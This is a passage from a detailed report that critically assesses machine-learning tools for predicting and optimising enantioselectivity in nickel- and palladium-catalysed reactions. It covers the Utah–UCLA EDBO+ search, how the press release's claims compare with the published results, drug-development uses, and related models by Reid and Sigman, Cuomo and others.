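Bucci then tested the suggested ligands in batches of four to six. The search moved between ligand classes as results came in, with BOX ligands in round 2 and PyOx ligands in rounds 3 and 4. It ended after four rounds and 26 ligands. Four rounds of up to six ligands make at most 24, so the round count may leave out a first batch. Garrido Torres and colleagues seem to count this way, since their seven rounds of three experiments make 21 reactions, but their total was 24.

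The three best ligands were all PyOx ligands:

| Ligand | Measured e.e. | ΔΔG‡ at 25 °C (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| L116 | 68% | 0.98 |
| L79 | 66% | 0.94 |
| L91 | 65% | 0.92 |

Gallarati and colleagues call the selectivity "modest". At 68% e.e., the product is an 84:16 mixture, well short of a typical good result of 95:5. The order of the three ligands means little, because their selectivities span only 0.06 kcal/mol, while two measurements of L6 in the styrene oxide reaction differed by 0.13 kcal/mol.

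PyOx ligands worked best for reaction I, although the best ligands in the published reactions used for pre-training were all BiIm, BiOx, PyIm or BOX. A chemist or a program that tried only the best ligands from earlier papers would have missed the PyOx class. The new measurements evidently corrected whatever preference the model had picked up from the published data.

The team used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) to find out which descriptors the model relied on. The method borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Suppose a model's average prediction is 0.6 kcal/mol. Knowing only descriptor X raises it to 0.8, knowing only Y raises it to 0.7, and knowing both raises it to 1.1. X adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.3. Y's share is 0.2 by the same rule, and the two shares add up to the whole rise of 0.5.

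For reaction I, buried volumes and atomic charges had the largest shares. Of the most important descriptors, 36% came from reductive elimination, 34% from the intermediate and 30% from radical capture. This nearly even split does not clearly indicate which step determines the selectivity, although six of the ten strongest descriptors came from reductive elimination. SHAP explains the model's predictions rather than the chemistry itself, and the model's training data contain almost ten times as many published results as new ones. The ranking may therefore reflect nickel couplings in general more than reaction I.

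### Were the best ligands among the 26?

Gallarati and colleagues conclude that EDBO+ found "the likely optimal ligands in this search space". This conclusion covers 169 ligands that nobody tested in this reaction, and it relies mainly on the model.

One reason they give for stopping is that the average expected improvement had fallen to about 5% for what would have been round 5. If this means 5% of the best value so far, another experiment would have gained about 0.05 kcal/mol on average, or two points of e.e. Garrido Torres and colleagues had stopped one of their searches at about 1%, though the two percentages may not be on the same scale. The average can also be low when a few ligands are promising but most are poor. And the calculation assumes that the model's uncertainties are accurate. If they are too small, the expected improvement is too small, and the search stops early.

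The model's MAE at round 4 was 0.33 kcal/mol, which the team calls acceptable, but an error of that size either way from L116's result covers a range from 50% to 80% e.e. If the errors follow a bell curve, an MAE of 0.33 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.41, and an untested ligand with a prediction of 0.60 kcal/mol would have an 18% chance of beating L116. With ten such ligands and independent errors, there would be an 86% chance that at least one beats L116. The errors of similar ligands are probably not independent, and the untested ligands may have much lower predictions. Still, the model was not accurate enough to rule out all 169 unless most of them had very low predictions.

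The three similar results from PyOx ligands are better evidence because they are measurements. They suggest that the search had reached a plateau within that class. Another class might still give better results, and each of the other four got only a share of the remaining experiments.

One way to judge how much the search helped is to compare it with picking 26 ligands at random. A random selection would include the single best of the 195 only 13% of the time, but at least one of the ten best 77% of the time and at least one of the 20 best 95% of the time. If ten or more of the ligands give around 68% e.e., random picks would probably have matched the result. If L116 is the best, or one of only two or three that good, random picks would usually have done worse.

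The article doesn't report this comparison or a search without pre-training, so how much each part of the system contributes is unknown. The 2021 simulations don't show this either, because they involved different reactions, different descriptors and searches over several conditions at once.

In the 2021 tests, EDBO did about as well on average with one-hot encoding as with computed descriptors. One-hot encoding gives each ligand or solvent its own yes-or-no column and contains no information about chemical similarity. It can work when several conditions vary, because a result for a ligand in one solvent helps predict how the same ligand will perform in another. In reaction I, only the ligand varied, so a model using one-hot encoding would rate every untested ligand equally and the search would be effectively random. Any advantage over random choice must therefore come from the descriptors,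 so the missing comparison would directly test the most original part of the system.

Pre-training on the 250 published results gave the model some information about what makes a nickel catalyst selective before the first experiment. But it may also have steered the early rounds towards ligand classes that had done well in other reactions, delaying the move to PyOx. The team could examine this without running another reaction by training one model with the published results and one without them, then comparing how well each predicts every batch from the batches before it. With only 26 results, the comparison would be rough but still useful.

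*Dynamic language model representations for multi-objective reaction optimisation* (Sin, Segura and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent and more fully tested optimiser, from the drug company Roche and the Swiss university EPFL, that replaces descriptors with text. A language model turns a written description of each set of conditions into numbers for a Gaussian process, and the two train together as results arrive. The team compared the system with descriptors from existing libraries and with one-hot encoding, running each search from 20 different random seeds. To reach 90% of the best achievable combination of yield and selectivity in a nickel-catalysed coupling, the new system took about 13 experiments on average after the first five, compared with about 24 for one-hot encoding and about 26 for the library descriptors. The lead shrank at a target of 95%, which took the new system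 24 experiments, one-hot encoding 30 and the library descriptors 28.

Those library descriptors represent ligands and solvents separately, so their weak performance is not evidence against descriptors from transition states. It does show that descriptors with a sound chemical basis may not speed up a search, and that a comparison is the only way to find out whether they do.

Sin and colleagues also used their system on an asymmetric hydrogenation with iridium and ruthenium catalysts. Two rounds of 96 experiments, covering less than 3% of the possible combinations, led to conditions that gave 99.6% e.e. and an 84% yield on a gram scale. This doesn't show that their optimiser is better than EDBO+, because the reaction was different and a robot ran seven times as many experiments. The search for reaction I covered only 195 ligands under one fixed set of conditions, so it could not show whether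 another solvent or temperature would have given a much higher e.e.

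## What the results mean for drug development

Most people who have heard of the system know it from Lisa Potter's University of Utah news release, or from outlets such as Drug Target Review that repeated its claims almost unchanged. Several of those claims are broader than the results in the *Nature* article.

### The release and the article

Gallarati and colleagues estimate that optimising structures with xTB instead of DFT cuts computing time "from months to days". This saving makes the approach feasible but doesn't in itself shorten any laboratory work, whereas Potter's subtitle describes a system "cutting months of lab work to days, at a fraction of the cost".

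Potter also writes that the system can screen tens of thousands of chemical structures. This is correct if every shape of every molecule counts as a structure, but many readers will have pictured tens of thousands of different molecules. The largest job covered about 70,000 shapes of only 195 ligands, or some 360 per ligand. At the reported speed of about 14 ligands a day, screening 10,000 ligands would take about two years.

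According to the release, the only training data were results from four academic papers, including earlier work by Doyle and Sigman. The article draws on at least eight papers. One reported the coupling of styrene oxides, three reported reactions A–C, and four reported reactions D–G. For reaction I, the search started from 250 published results. Potter may have had D–G in mind, but none of those four papers came from Doyle's or Sigman's group. The broader point about small data sets is fair, since the regressions in the first two case studies used 52, about 40 and 46 results.

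Bucci's estimate, 5 to 10 reactions instead of 50 to 60, can be compared with the experiments that the team reports:

| Search | Ligands available | Ligands tested |
|---|---|---|
| Product 16 | 44 | 3 |
| Product 23 | 44 | 9 |
| Reaction I | 195 | 26 |

The 44 ligands are the 28 alternatives to L6 in the original set plus the 16 added later. Product 23 fits Bucci's estimate well. Reaction I needed more experiments, but it also had far more candidates.

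The middle column overstates the saving, because few chemists would test every available ligand. They would try a handful, guided by experience, and stop when the results were good enough or time ran out. The article does not compare the system with chemists working that way. The table also leaves out the 52 experiments that supplied the training data for products 16 and 23. A company would have to run such experiments itself unless another laboratory had already published a ligand screen for the reaction.

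Avoiding a reaction saves more time when the chemist does not already have the ligand. Gutiérrez-Valencia, Schleinitz and colleagues (2026), in *BUNNY*, describe similar nickel couplings from the Doyle and Sigman groups and Sarah Reisman's group at the California Institute of Technology. Each reaction takes 18 to 24 hours of stirring at room temperature, and a chemist can run many side by side. A chemist who already had all the ligands might finish 50 reactions in a week or two. The "weeks or months" that Bucci hopes to save must therefore come largely from not having to order or make ligands.

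Neither the release nor the article gives the cost of the ligands, the computing or the chemists' time. The "fraction of the cost" claim is plausible for the calculations, but nobody has measured the savings for a drug project.

### Where a drug maker could use it

Potter presents the work as a help to drug discovery, and it could speed up discovery indirectly by making test compounds easier to obtain. But the system doesn't help chemists choose which molecule to make, and it can't predict whether a compound will bind to its target or harm the liver. Sigman's main argument concerns a later stage of drug development.

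Sigman gives the example of a company that needs a large quantity of a compound for a clinical trial. Its chemists find a suitable reaction in the literature, but nobody has run it on their compound. Sigman says the tool could be "highly applicable" here, because the time spent optimising a reaction is so important in building a drug. He says a faster process "could make the difference" when a molecule has to move from phase one to phase two. Phase one trials mainly test safety, usually in a few dozen people. Phase two trials test whether the drug works, in more patients and often for longer, so they need more material. Chemists who need only the first few grams can make a racemate and throw half of it away, but when they need many kilograms, the discarded half becomes a serious expense.

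The first case study is a small version of this problem, and a company could follow the same steps with its own substrates. At 14 combinations a day, computing structures for 52 training reactions would take about four days, and computing them for the company's compound with 45 candidate ligands would take about three more. Real drug intermediates would probably take longer, because they tend to be larger and more flexible than styrene oxide. The company would also need a licence for Gaussian 16 and templates for the mechanism. The team has posted its templates for the nickel reactions, but a company using another metal would have to compute new ones.

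Chemists who have to commit weeks of work to a prediction will want to know its basis. Doyle says the workflow is "not a black box" and that chemists can learn from the predictions "even if they're off". Gutiérrez-Valencia and colleagues learned from a wrong prediction by a related model, in which bulkier ligands were linked to higher selectivity. The model predicted about 50% e.e. for a BOX ligand with bulky tert-butyl groups, but the ligand gave an almost racemic product in both reactions they tried. They concluded that the groups probably prevent the ligand from binding properly to nickel, a problem that probably none of the ligands in the training data had. The failure showed that selectivity stops rising with bulk when the groups interfere with binding in this way.

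Doyle's point applies best to the simplest models. An equation with three descriptors is easy to read, even if chemists disagree about what the descriptors mean. An ensemble of ten equations is harder to interpret, and Gallarati and colleagues acknowledge that the large number of inputs makes it hard to identify the most important ones.

### What the tests left out

None of the experiments involved a drug candidate. Products 16 and 23 are fairly small alcohols. A drug intermediate may carry several nitrogen atoms or other groups that can bind to nickel, and the reaction might then follow a path that the templates don't include.

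The models also don't predict yield, which matters to a company at least as much as e.e. does. *A Predictive Betaine Organocatalyst Platform for Asymmetric 1,3-Dipolar Cycloadditions* (Pfitzer, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a statistical model for a metal-free reaction. The model predicted high e.e. for some new substrates that then failed to react at all.

Gutiérrez-Valencia and colleagues dealt with yield separately. For two couplings of aryl iodides, they could use a single angle within the ligand to rule out unproductive ligands. Every ligand with an angle below 100° gave a yield under 30%, while those above that threshold gave mixed results. They found no comparable rule for couplings of acyl chlorides, so they improved the yield of a new acyl chloride coupling by experiment. They first screened 31 ligands, the most selective of which gave 83% e.e. but a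 yield of only 15%. They then ran 41 reactions with EDBO+, varying the solvent, additives, temperature and other conditions for the three best ligands. The final conditions gave a 56% yield with 78% e.e.

That project took 72 experiments for a reaction closely related to a known one, more than half of them after the ligand screen. The reaction conditions can also undo the benefit of a well-chosen ligand. After four rounds, the yield had doubled to 31%, but the e.e. had fallen to 43%.

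Gallarati and colleagues say that leaving the solvent out of the descriptors may have weakened the correlations, but argue that the models still work well enough across different reactions. Process chemists, however, normally have to choose the solvent and other conditions together with the catalyst. For the asymmetric hydrogenation that Sin and colleagues optimised, the options were 32 catalysts, nine bases, seven solvents and four combinations of base amount and temperature, which gave 8,064 possible sets of conditions.

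Another gap is the small scale of the experiments. Gutiérrez-Valencia and colleagues screened their new coupling with about 15 milligrams of the aziridine, using 10 nickel atoms and 22 ligand molecules for every 100 aziridine molecules. In the same proportions, a kilogram of the aziridine would need about 260 grams of a chiral ligand with a molar mass of 350 grams per mole. Process chemists would try to use much less, and a slightly less selective ligand that works in smaller amounts could be the better choice. Some of the reactions also depend on light, which doesn't reach far into a large vessel, or on manganese powder, which needs thorough stirring. The selectivity measured in a vial may therefore fall when chemists use less ligand or a larger vessel.

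### Purity and the other ways to reach it

The acceptable e.e. varies from drug to drug because it depends on what the unwanted form does in the body. Makers of single-enantiomer drugs usually aim for about 99% e.e. or more in the finished substance. At 25 °C, a reaction would need a ΔΔG‡ of 3.1 kcal/mol to reach 99% on its own. L66 gave 1.47 kcal/mol for product 23, and even the 1.94 predicted for L122 in reaction H corresponds to only 93% e.e.

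A reaction can be useful below 99% because makers can purify the product afterwards, but a better starting mixture saves material. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Chemical Literature and Molecular Graphs*, call the difference between 88% and 95% e.e. numerically small but decisive in practice. Going from 88% to 95% cuts the unwanted form from 6% to 2.5% of the product. The energy difference is 0.54 kcal/mol, about twice the average error of the Utah–UCLA models in their harder tests. The models could therefore often miss a difference that matters to a manufacturer.

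Recrystallisation is a common way to purify such a mixture. In many compounds the two enantiomers tend to crystallise together in equal numbers, so removing the unwanted form also removes an equal amount of the wanted one. A hundred grams of product with 74% e.e. contains 87 grams of the wanted form and 13 of the other. Removing those 13 grams also removes 13 grams of the wanted form, leaving at most 74 grams of pure product. At 85% e.e., the limit is 85 grams. In this simple case the e.e. is also the largest percentage of the material that a chemist can recover pure, so the value of the gain from L66 is easy to work out, although actual losses are usually greater.

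A company can also separate a racemate, a process called resolution. Chemists often add a single enantiomer of another compound, which forms a salt with each enantiomer in the racemate. The two salts are not mirror images of each other, so one can crystallise while the other stays dissolved. Chemists can sometimes convert the unwanted enantiomer and use it again. In preferential crystallisation, which needs no second compound, they seed a solution of the racemate with crystals of one enantiomer, and more of that enantiomer crystallises on them. *Direct-inject liquid-chromatography enables an autonomous continuous preferential crystallization platform* presents crystallisation as a simple, scalable alternative to catalysis with expensive chiral ligands. But seeding works only for the minority of racemates whose enantiomers form separate crystals.

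Other routes avoid the racemate, and the review *Chiral (Stereoselective) Drugs, Asymmetric Synthesis, and Racemic Resolution Methods* covers several of them. Chemists can start from a natural compound that already has the right handedness, if a suitable one exists. They can attach a chiral group that steers the reaction and remove it later, but this adds steps and lowers the yield. Or they can use an enzyme, which is itself chiral and can be extremely selective, if they can find or engineer one that accepts their substrate.

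According to *Imine-Oxazoline (ImOx)*, chemists make more than 90% of chiral molecules with stoichiometric methods, which consume chiral material or separate a racemate instead of relying on a small amount of chiral catalyst. Asymmetric catalysis accounts for the rest, and nickel couplings are only one part of that. A company would choose a nickel coupling when it shortens the route or replaces a wasteful step. Better predictions could lead companies to choose one more often, because finding a ligand is one of the things that slow the adoption of catalysis.

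### Buying a ligand, or its mirror image

The supply of ligands is a particular problem for this system because every ligand in the Utah–UCLA study binds through nitrogen. *Imine-Oxazoline (ImOx)* reports that suppliers sell more than four times as many chiral phosphorus ligands as chiral nitrogen ligands. Only about 47% of the ligands in the last search were for sale. If the 26 that the team tested were typical, about 14 of them would have had to be synthesized.

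Without a model, a chemist will naturally start with ligands from a catalogue. Predictions are most useful for ligands that aren't in one, because the chemist has to make them first and a wrong decision wastes much more work than a single reaction. L144, one of the two false positives for product 23, is among four ligands for which the article gives new characterisation data, so the team probably had to make it.

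Chemists rarely need a new ligand just to obtain the opposite enantiomer of a product. If they replace a ligand with its mirror image, every transition state also becomes its mirror image and keeps the same energy, so the ratio stays the same but the other enantiomer becomes the major product. In *Rhodium-catalyzed atropodivergent hydroamination of alkynes by leveraging two potential enantiodetermining steps*, Mi, Wu and colleagues note that chemists nearly always need two catalysts of opposite handedness to make both enantiomers. They describe an exception in which changing an achiral acid allowed the same or a very similar rhodium catalyst to produce either one.

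This is why the models concentrate on how selective a reaction is. A company that gets 95% of the wrong enantiomer has nearly solved its problem, as long as it can obtain the mirror-image ligand. That ligand may not be available, because chemists make many nitrogen ligands from amino acids, which occur in nature mostly in one form. Similarly, the original separation process for the phosphorus ligand sSPhos delivered only its R form. A collaboration between the University of Cambridge and AstraZeneca had to develop a new process to supply both forms in quantity (Sharif, Svejstrup and colleagues, 2026, *Optimization of a Resolution Process Allowing Access to Both Enantiomers*).

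The sign of ΔΔG‡ indicates which enantiomer a ligand favours, and it is unclear whether the Utah–UCLA models can predict that sign. All the values that Gallarati and colleagues plot or list are positive, so either no ligand reversed the preference or the team recorded only the size of each energy difference.

Ligands of the same handedness can favour opposite enantiomers. Gutiérrez-Valencia and colleagues keep track of the sign and convert every result to the value expected for the same hand of ligand. A BiOx and a BOX ligand favoured the same enantiomer in the coupling of a benzylic chloride with an aryl iodide, with 71% and 79% e.e. When an acyl chloride replaced the aryl iodide, they favoured opposite enantiomers, with 38% and 90% e.e. The second pair of results differs by 2.2 kcal/mol with the sign included, compared with 1.3 kcal/mol without it.

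A chemist would notice a reversal from the first result and could switch to the mirror-image ligand. Ignoring the sign can do more harm in a regression. Suppose three increasingly bulky ligands have values of 0.6, 0 and −0.6 kcal/mol, which a straight line fits perfectly. Without the signs, the values become 0.6, 0 and 0.6, and the best straight line is flat, which wrongly suggests that bulk has no effect.

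### Use since publication

Sigman co-wrote the two 2026 papers that come closest to a follow-up, but neither uses the xTB pipeline. In one, Gutiérrez-Valencia and colleagues cite the *Nature* article as support for taking descriptors from structures that resemble the real reaction. Their library, however, contains DFT descriptors for 1,106 free ligands and for the same ligands on nickel with two hydrogen or two fluorine atoms. It has no substrates, so chemists can look up a ligand instead of computing new transition states for every reaction. In the other, Pfitzer and colleagues, mostly at the University of Stuttgart, computed separate descriptors for catalysts and substrates and trained their model on 146 reactions.

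Neither paper is an independent test of the Utah–UCLA system, and neither has an author from a drug company. Companies could still already be running the system on their own compounds, because the team's code and data are freely available and companies seldom publish how they choose a ligand for a drug in development.

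## Other ways of reusing data from related reactions

Seven years before the nickel models appeared, Sigman had tried to apply results from one reaction to another. In *Holistic Prediction of Enantioselectivity in Asymmetric Catalysis*, Reid and Sigman (2019) fitted a single linear equation to 367 published results from 17 kinds of reaction.

### One equation for 367 reactions

All 17 reactions form an amine by adding a nucleophile, a molecule that donates a pair of electrons, to an imine, which has a carbon–nitrogen double bond. The catalyst is a metal-free phosphoric acid built on two linked naphthalene units, whose fixed twist makes it chiral. Chemists tune it by changing the aromatic groups on either side of the acid. The acid steers the reaction through weak forces such as hydrogen bonds.

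Reid and Sigman described each component separately, using DFT to obtain Sterimol widths, charges, bond lengths, vibrations and orbital energies for the imines, nucleophiles and catalysts. Solvents have no common skeleton on which to measure these properties, so they used simpler numbers that a program can calculate from a drawing of the molecule, such as its size and shape. They also included concentrations and whether the chemists had added molecular sieves. *Predicting the stereoselectivity of chemical reactions by composite machine learning method*, which reuses most of the data, lists 282 descriptors: 160 for the solvent, 85 for the catalyst, 22 for the imine and 15 for the nucleophile.

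The double bond of an imine does not rotate freely, so the group on the nitrogen points either away from the larger group on the carbon (the E form) or towards it (the Z form). If the nucleophile attacks from the same side in both cases, the two forms give opposite enantiomers. Reid and Sigman therefore used the handedness of each product to infer which form had reacted. They gave the e.e. a plus sign for E and a minus sign for Z, so the sign in their data indicates the reaction path.

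The final equation has six terms and an R² of 0.88. The imine's charges have the largest coefficients. In two Strecker reactions, which add cyanide to an imine, the e.e. was +99% for one imine and −80% for another under the same conditions, a range of 3.5 kcal/mol from changing the imine alone.

The R² partly reflects this wide range. Suppose half the reactions average +1.5 kcal/mol and half −1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each half. A model that only told E from Z and predicted the average for that half would reach an R² of 0.86, but it would not help in choosing a catalyst for a given imine. Reid and Sigman therefore also fitted separate equations to 204 E reactions and 147 Z reactions. For a new reaction, the general equation first predicts the sign, and the E or Z equation then refines the number.

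They tried this on three sets of reactions from the literature:

| Reaction | New to the model | Results | Average error, general equation (kcal/mol) | Average error, E or Z equation (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enecarbamates and benzoyl imines | Nucleophile | 15 | 0.37 | 0.24 (E) |
| Hydrogenation of alkynyl ketimines | Imine and catalyst | 15 | Higher than for the Z equation | 0.30 (Z) |
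| Thiols and benzoyl imines | Catalyst, and every result for this reaction | 34 | 0.65 | 0.67 (E) |

The predicted handedness was right in all three. In the second, the general equation did worse because it described the nucleophile only by category, so it did not account for the benefit of a large nucleophile.

The thiol results came from Scott Denmark's group, which had run 2,150 experiments with 43 catalysts and 25 products to train its own machine learning models. Reid and Sigman removed all the thiol additions from their training data, refitted the equations and predicted the results for Denmark's best catalyst. The general equation's predictions were within five percentage points of the measured e.e. for 26 of the 34 reactions, although its average error was 0.65 kcal/mol. An error of that size changes the e.e. little near the top of the scale, where at 25 °C it turns a true 98% into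 a prediction of 94% or 99%.

The test also covered only one catalyst. The equation correctly predicted that this very selective catalyst would be selective, but a chemist choosing among 43 catalysts needs to know whether the equation would have ranked that one first.

### What separate descriptions cost

Describing the components separately saves much computing. For twenty imines, ten nucleophiles and thirty catalysts, a chemist needs 60 sets of calculations to assemble the rows for all 6,000 possible reactions. The Utah–UCLA pipeline needs new structures for every combination, and at 14 combinations a day, 6,000 would take more than a year. Describing components separately also allows columns for the solvent, which the nickel models leave out.

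This approach requires more experiments. Gallarati and colleagues call it data hungry because the regression has to infer from the results alone how the components fit together. The size of the table is not the reason, since their own first model with varying substrates started from 1,251 columns, more than four times as many as the 282 for the imine reactions.

The tests in which Reid and Sigman left out whole reactions are consistent with this. The equation predicted most of the omitted reactions well, and they could remove up to seven with little change in the fit. They attributed some poor predictions to structural features that the remaining data did not represent well enough. Pooling 17 reactions, rather than the three or four in the nickel data sets, makes such gaps less common.

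A large collection of reactions also helps when the mechanism changes. The equation for E imines does not include the nucleophile's size, so a chemist could use almost any nucleophile as long as the imine and catalyst are well matched, whereas the nucleophile's largest width has the greatest weight in the equation for Z imines. A single equation would have obscured this difference. Reid and Sigman could separate the two patterns because they had well over a hundred results for each path and could assign each reaction to a path by the product's handedness.

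Neither condition holds for the nickel couplings. A product's e.e. does not show whether radical capture or reductive elimination determined it, and a few dozen results are too few to split into groups.

### A neural network trained on 17 ligands

Chemists at Yale University and the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim also took descriptors from transition states, but with full DFT and for a single reaction. In *Feed-Forward Neural Network for Predicting Enantioselectivity of the Asymmetric Negishi Reaction*, Cuomo, Ibarraran and colleagues (2023) modelled a palladium-catalysed coupling that joins two aromatic rings. The product is chiral even though none of its carbons has four different neighbours, because bulky groups next to the new bond stop the rings from turning past each other, locking them into a left-handed or right-handed twist.

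Earlier work had supplied results for 17 phosphorus ligands with the same backbone. Bulky groups at carbon C2 and electron-donating groups on a lower ring both raised the selectivity, but combining the best features did not produce the best ligand. The team computed the transition states leading to each enantiomer for all 17 ligands. It then measured bond lengths and angles, the palladium's distance from the plane of its neighbours, the electrons around particular atoms and the weak attraction between ligand and substrates.

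A feed-forward neural network passes such numbers through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and, in this network, replaces a negative total with zero. The network has 15 inputs, two hidden layers of 15 nodes each and a single output. It therefore has 496 adjustable numbers for 17 results, whereas each nickel equation has four or five.

To check for overfitting, Cuomo and colleagues left out one ligand at a time and predicted its result from the other 16. The RMSE was 6.9, apparently in percentage points of one enantiomer's share of the product. Near a 75:25 mixture, that error corresponds to a little over 0.2 kcal/mol at 25 °C, similar to the errors of the nickel models. Near 90:10, it corresponds to between about 0.4 and 0.7 kcal/mol. The correlation vanished when the team shuffled the results among the ligands or replaced the data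 with random numbers, so the network had learned some real pattern.

The leave-one-out figure is probably still too favourable, because the team chose the 15 inputs by hand after checking how each feature correlated with selectivity. Two automatic ways of condensing the features gave much larger errors of 12.9 and 18.6. The network's flexibility didn't add much either, since a completely linear version had an RMSE of 7.8.

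New ligands provide better evidence. The team measured ten, but used them to choose among five versions of the model, so they were no longer an independent test. On three more, the model's RMSE was 7.73. The team then designed a series of ligands, ran them through the model and selected one, L31, to make. The model predicted a ratio of 11:89 (78% e.e.), and the experiment gave 6:94 (88% e.e.). None of the 30 earlier ligands had been as selective. The model thus found a better ligand outside the range of its training data, as a process chemist would want, but the team tested the finished model on only four ligands.

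Jonathan Goodman, a chemist at the University of Cambridge who was not involved in the project, told Chemistry World that chemistry has far less data than the text used to train large language models. Even PubChem, a database with more than a hundred million molecules, is tiny by comparison. Goodman saw the combination of experiments, DFT and human insight as a way to manage with less data. The gap between the hand-picked and automatic inputs shows that human insight contributed substantially here.

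### Does the cheaper method lose too much?

Cuomo and colleagues also compared several kinds of input. A network given only descriptors of the ligand predicted values close to the average in every case. This agrees with the nickel benchmark, in which structures closer to the real reaction gave better models.

With structures from xTB, the fast method that the Utah–UCLA system relies on, the RMSE rose to 12.0. For a ligand called L29, which gave almost equal amounts of the two enantiomers (49:51), the network using DFT structures predicted 39:61 and the one using xTB structures predicted 15:85. The xTB version did not capture the importance of a group at C2. Cuomo and colleagues suggest that accurate geometries may be essential for estimating the ligand's electronic effect.

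But they used xTB differently for the Negishi reaction, pushing the two carbons together step by step and taking the highest-energy point as a rough transition state. Gallarati and colleagues optimise each structure until it is a true transition state, and average over many conformers. Their benchmark of 29 nickel ligands showed no loss of accuracy compared with DFT on simpler structures. The Negishi result may therefore be due more to the shortcut than to xTB itself, or xTB may describe phosphorus ligands on palladium less well. Testing fully optimised xTB structures for the same 17 ligands would help to distinguish between these explanations.

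Predicting from DFT energies alone had a similar weakness. For L27, a ligand with no group at C2, the calculation gave a ratio of 79:21, while the network predicted 47:53 and the experiment gave 54:46. The energies came from the same transition states as the network's inputs, so the structures contained useful information that was missing from their energy difference.

The article gives no computing times, but the number of structures indicates the amount of work. Each ligand needs two transition states, one for each enantiomer of the product, which makes 34 for the 17 training ligands and 62 with the 14 ligands that the team tested itself. The team optimised them without solvent, using a common form of DFT that takes fairly little computing time, and then recalculated the energies with a better one. That is manageable for a research group, unlike the 70,000 or so geometries of the Utah–UCLA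 search. A chemist with a few dozen fairly rigid ligands may therefore not need xTB.

### From palladium to nickel

In 2025 chemists extended the use of related data to reactions with a different metal. They wanted a nickel catalyst for an asymmetric Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, which joins two aromatic rings using a boron compound and can produce the same kind of locked twist as the Negishi coupling. Such reactions had been studied extensively with palladium but very little with nickel. The team trained a model on the many palladium results and a small number for nickel with SadPhos ligands, a family of chiral phosphorus ligands, and used it to choose new SadPhos ligands for nickel.

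With the predicted ligand, the team obtained what it describes as the first nickel-catalysed Suzuki–Miyaura coupling to control the twist. The ligand suited a broad range of substrates and worked on a gram scale. The chemists also used the nickel and palladium reactions one after the other to make a chain of three naphthalene units, controlling the twist at both bonds between them.

A few nickel results can be enough to predict others if the ligands affect both metals in a similar way. Suppose four ligands give 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 kcal/mol with palladium, and the first two give 0.3 and 0.5 with nickel. A straight line through the two pairs predicts 0.7 and 0.9 for the others. The palladium data supply the order of the ligands, and the nickel data only adjust the scale. But a line fits any two points exactly, so the fit can't show whether the third and fourth ligands behave quite differently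 on nickel. Real models use many descriptors instead of one line, but they have the same problem when there are few results for the new metal.

Assuming that the two metals behave alike is reasonable but risky. Nickel lies directly above palladium in the periodic table, and both can bind two fragments and join them by reductive elimination. But nickel gains or loses single electrons much more readily, which is why it can capture radicals in the couplings that Gallarati and colleagues study. Palladium data would be a poor match for a nickel reaction of that sort. The 2025 team supported the proposed link with DFT calculations on the new nickel system. A selective ligand is weaker evidence, because the nickel results alone might have led to it. Comparing the model with one trained only on the nickel results measures what the palladium data contributed.

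### The same idea applied to yield

Knowledge of the mechanism may also help predict whether a ligand or substrate gives any useful amount of product, which the nickel models do not address. *Mechanism-based features* tests this on a Mizoroki–Heck C-glycosylation, a coupling that attaches a carbon group to a sugar. The study first sets out the steps of the reaction, then turns that knowledge into descriptors instead of computing transition states. It presents these descriptors as a complement to quantum-chemical ones.

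The model predicts whether a reaction is likely to proceed under standard conditions, which is often more useful early in a project than an exact yield. With little training data, the new descriptors raised the F1 score by up to 25% and balanced accuracy by up to 14%. F1 combines the share of reactions predicted to work that do work with the share of working reactions that the model identifies.

F1 and balanced accuracy can rise by different amounts because F1 ignores failures that the model correctly rejects. Suppose that 20 of 100 reactions work and a chemist has time to run only the 20 that a model picks. If ten of them succeed, the model's F1 is 50%, but its balanced accuracy is 69% because it also rejects 70 of the 80 failures. If 14 of a better model's 20 picks succeed, F1 rises by 20 points to 70%, while balanced accuracy rises by only 12.5 points to 81%.

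Both reported gains are maximum values from one type of reaction. They suggest that knowledge of a mechanism can partly make up for missing data, but they don't show that descriptors written for one reaction work in another. A filter of this kind would still suit the Utah–UCLA system, since it might have ruled out the BOX ligands that made almost no product in reaction D.

### What has to stay the same

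Each model relies on a different part of the mechanism being the same in the old reactions and the new one:

| Model | What has to be shared | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reid and Sigman | The catalyst directs the nucleophile to the same side, so the product's handedness reveals an E or Z imine | A nucleophile attacks from the other side, and the result goes into the wrong group |
| Cuomo and colleagues | The step that joins the two carbons fixes the ratio for every ligand | With a new ligand, an earlier step fixes it, and the descriptors come from the wrong structure |
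| Palladium to nickel | Both metals follow the same steps and respond to ligands alike | Nickel reacts through radicals or in a different charge state |
| *Mechanism-based features* | Reactions fail for the reasons that the descriptors cover | A new substrate destroys the catalyst or reacts in some other way |

A good fit is weak evidence that reactions share a mechanism. Reid and Sigman take the success of one equation across many reactions as a sign that the transition states are fundamentally similar. This is plausible, and the three tests on new reactions support it. But a bulky catalyst can affect two different mechanisms in the same way, and one equation will then fit both until a new substrate affects them differently. A poor fit is just as ambiguous, because the reactions may share a mechanism while the equation lacks a necessary descriptor.

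Cuomo and colleagues recommend their method for reactions whose mechanism chemists already understand. This is sensible advice, but it excludes many new reactions, for which borrowed data would be most valuable. For those reactions, a chemist can run a few experiments before making a new ligand, to test whether the trend from the old reaction still holds. The ligands tested should cover the whole range of predictions, including some predicted to perform badly. If those turn out to be among the best, the trend does not hold. Testing only the top prediction could not show this, because one disappointing result might be an ordinary error.

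## Neural networks trained on larger reaction collections

In the approaches compared above, chemists decide which properties of the molecules or the mechanism matter. A neural network can instead start from molecular structures like those a chemist would draw and learn from measured results which features to use. It doesn't need transition states or hand-picked properties such as charge and buried volume. But because it has to learn everything from the results, it usually needs hundreds or thousands of them.

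### From a drawing to a prediction

Researchers commonly represent a molecule for such a network in one of three ways. A SMILES string is a line of text that represents the molecule, so ethanol becomes CCO. A fingerprint is a list of zeros and ones that shows which small fragments the molecule contains. A molecular graph lists the atoms and the bonds between them.

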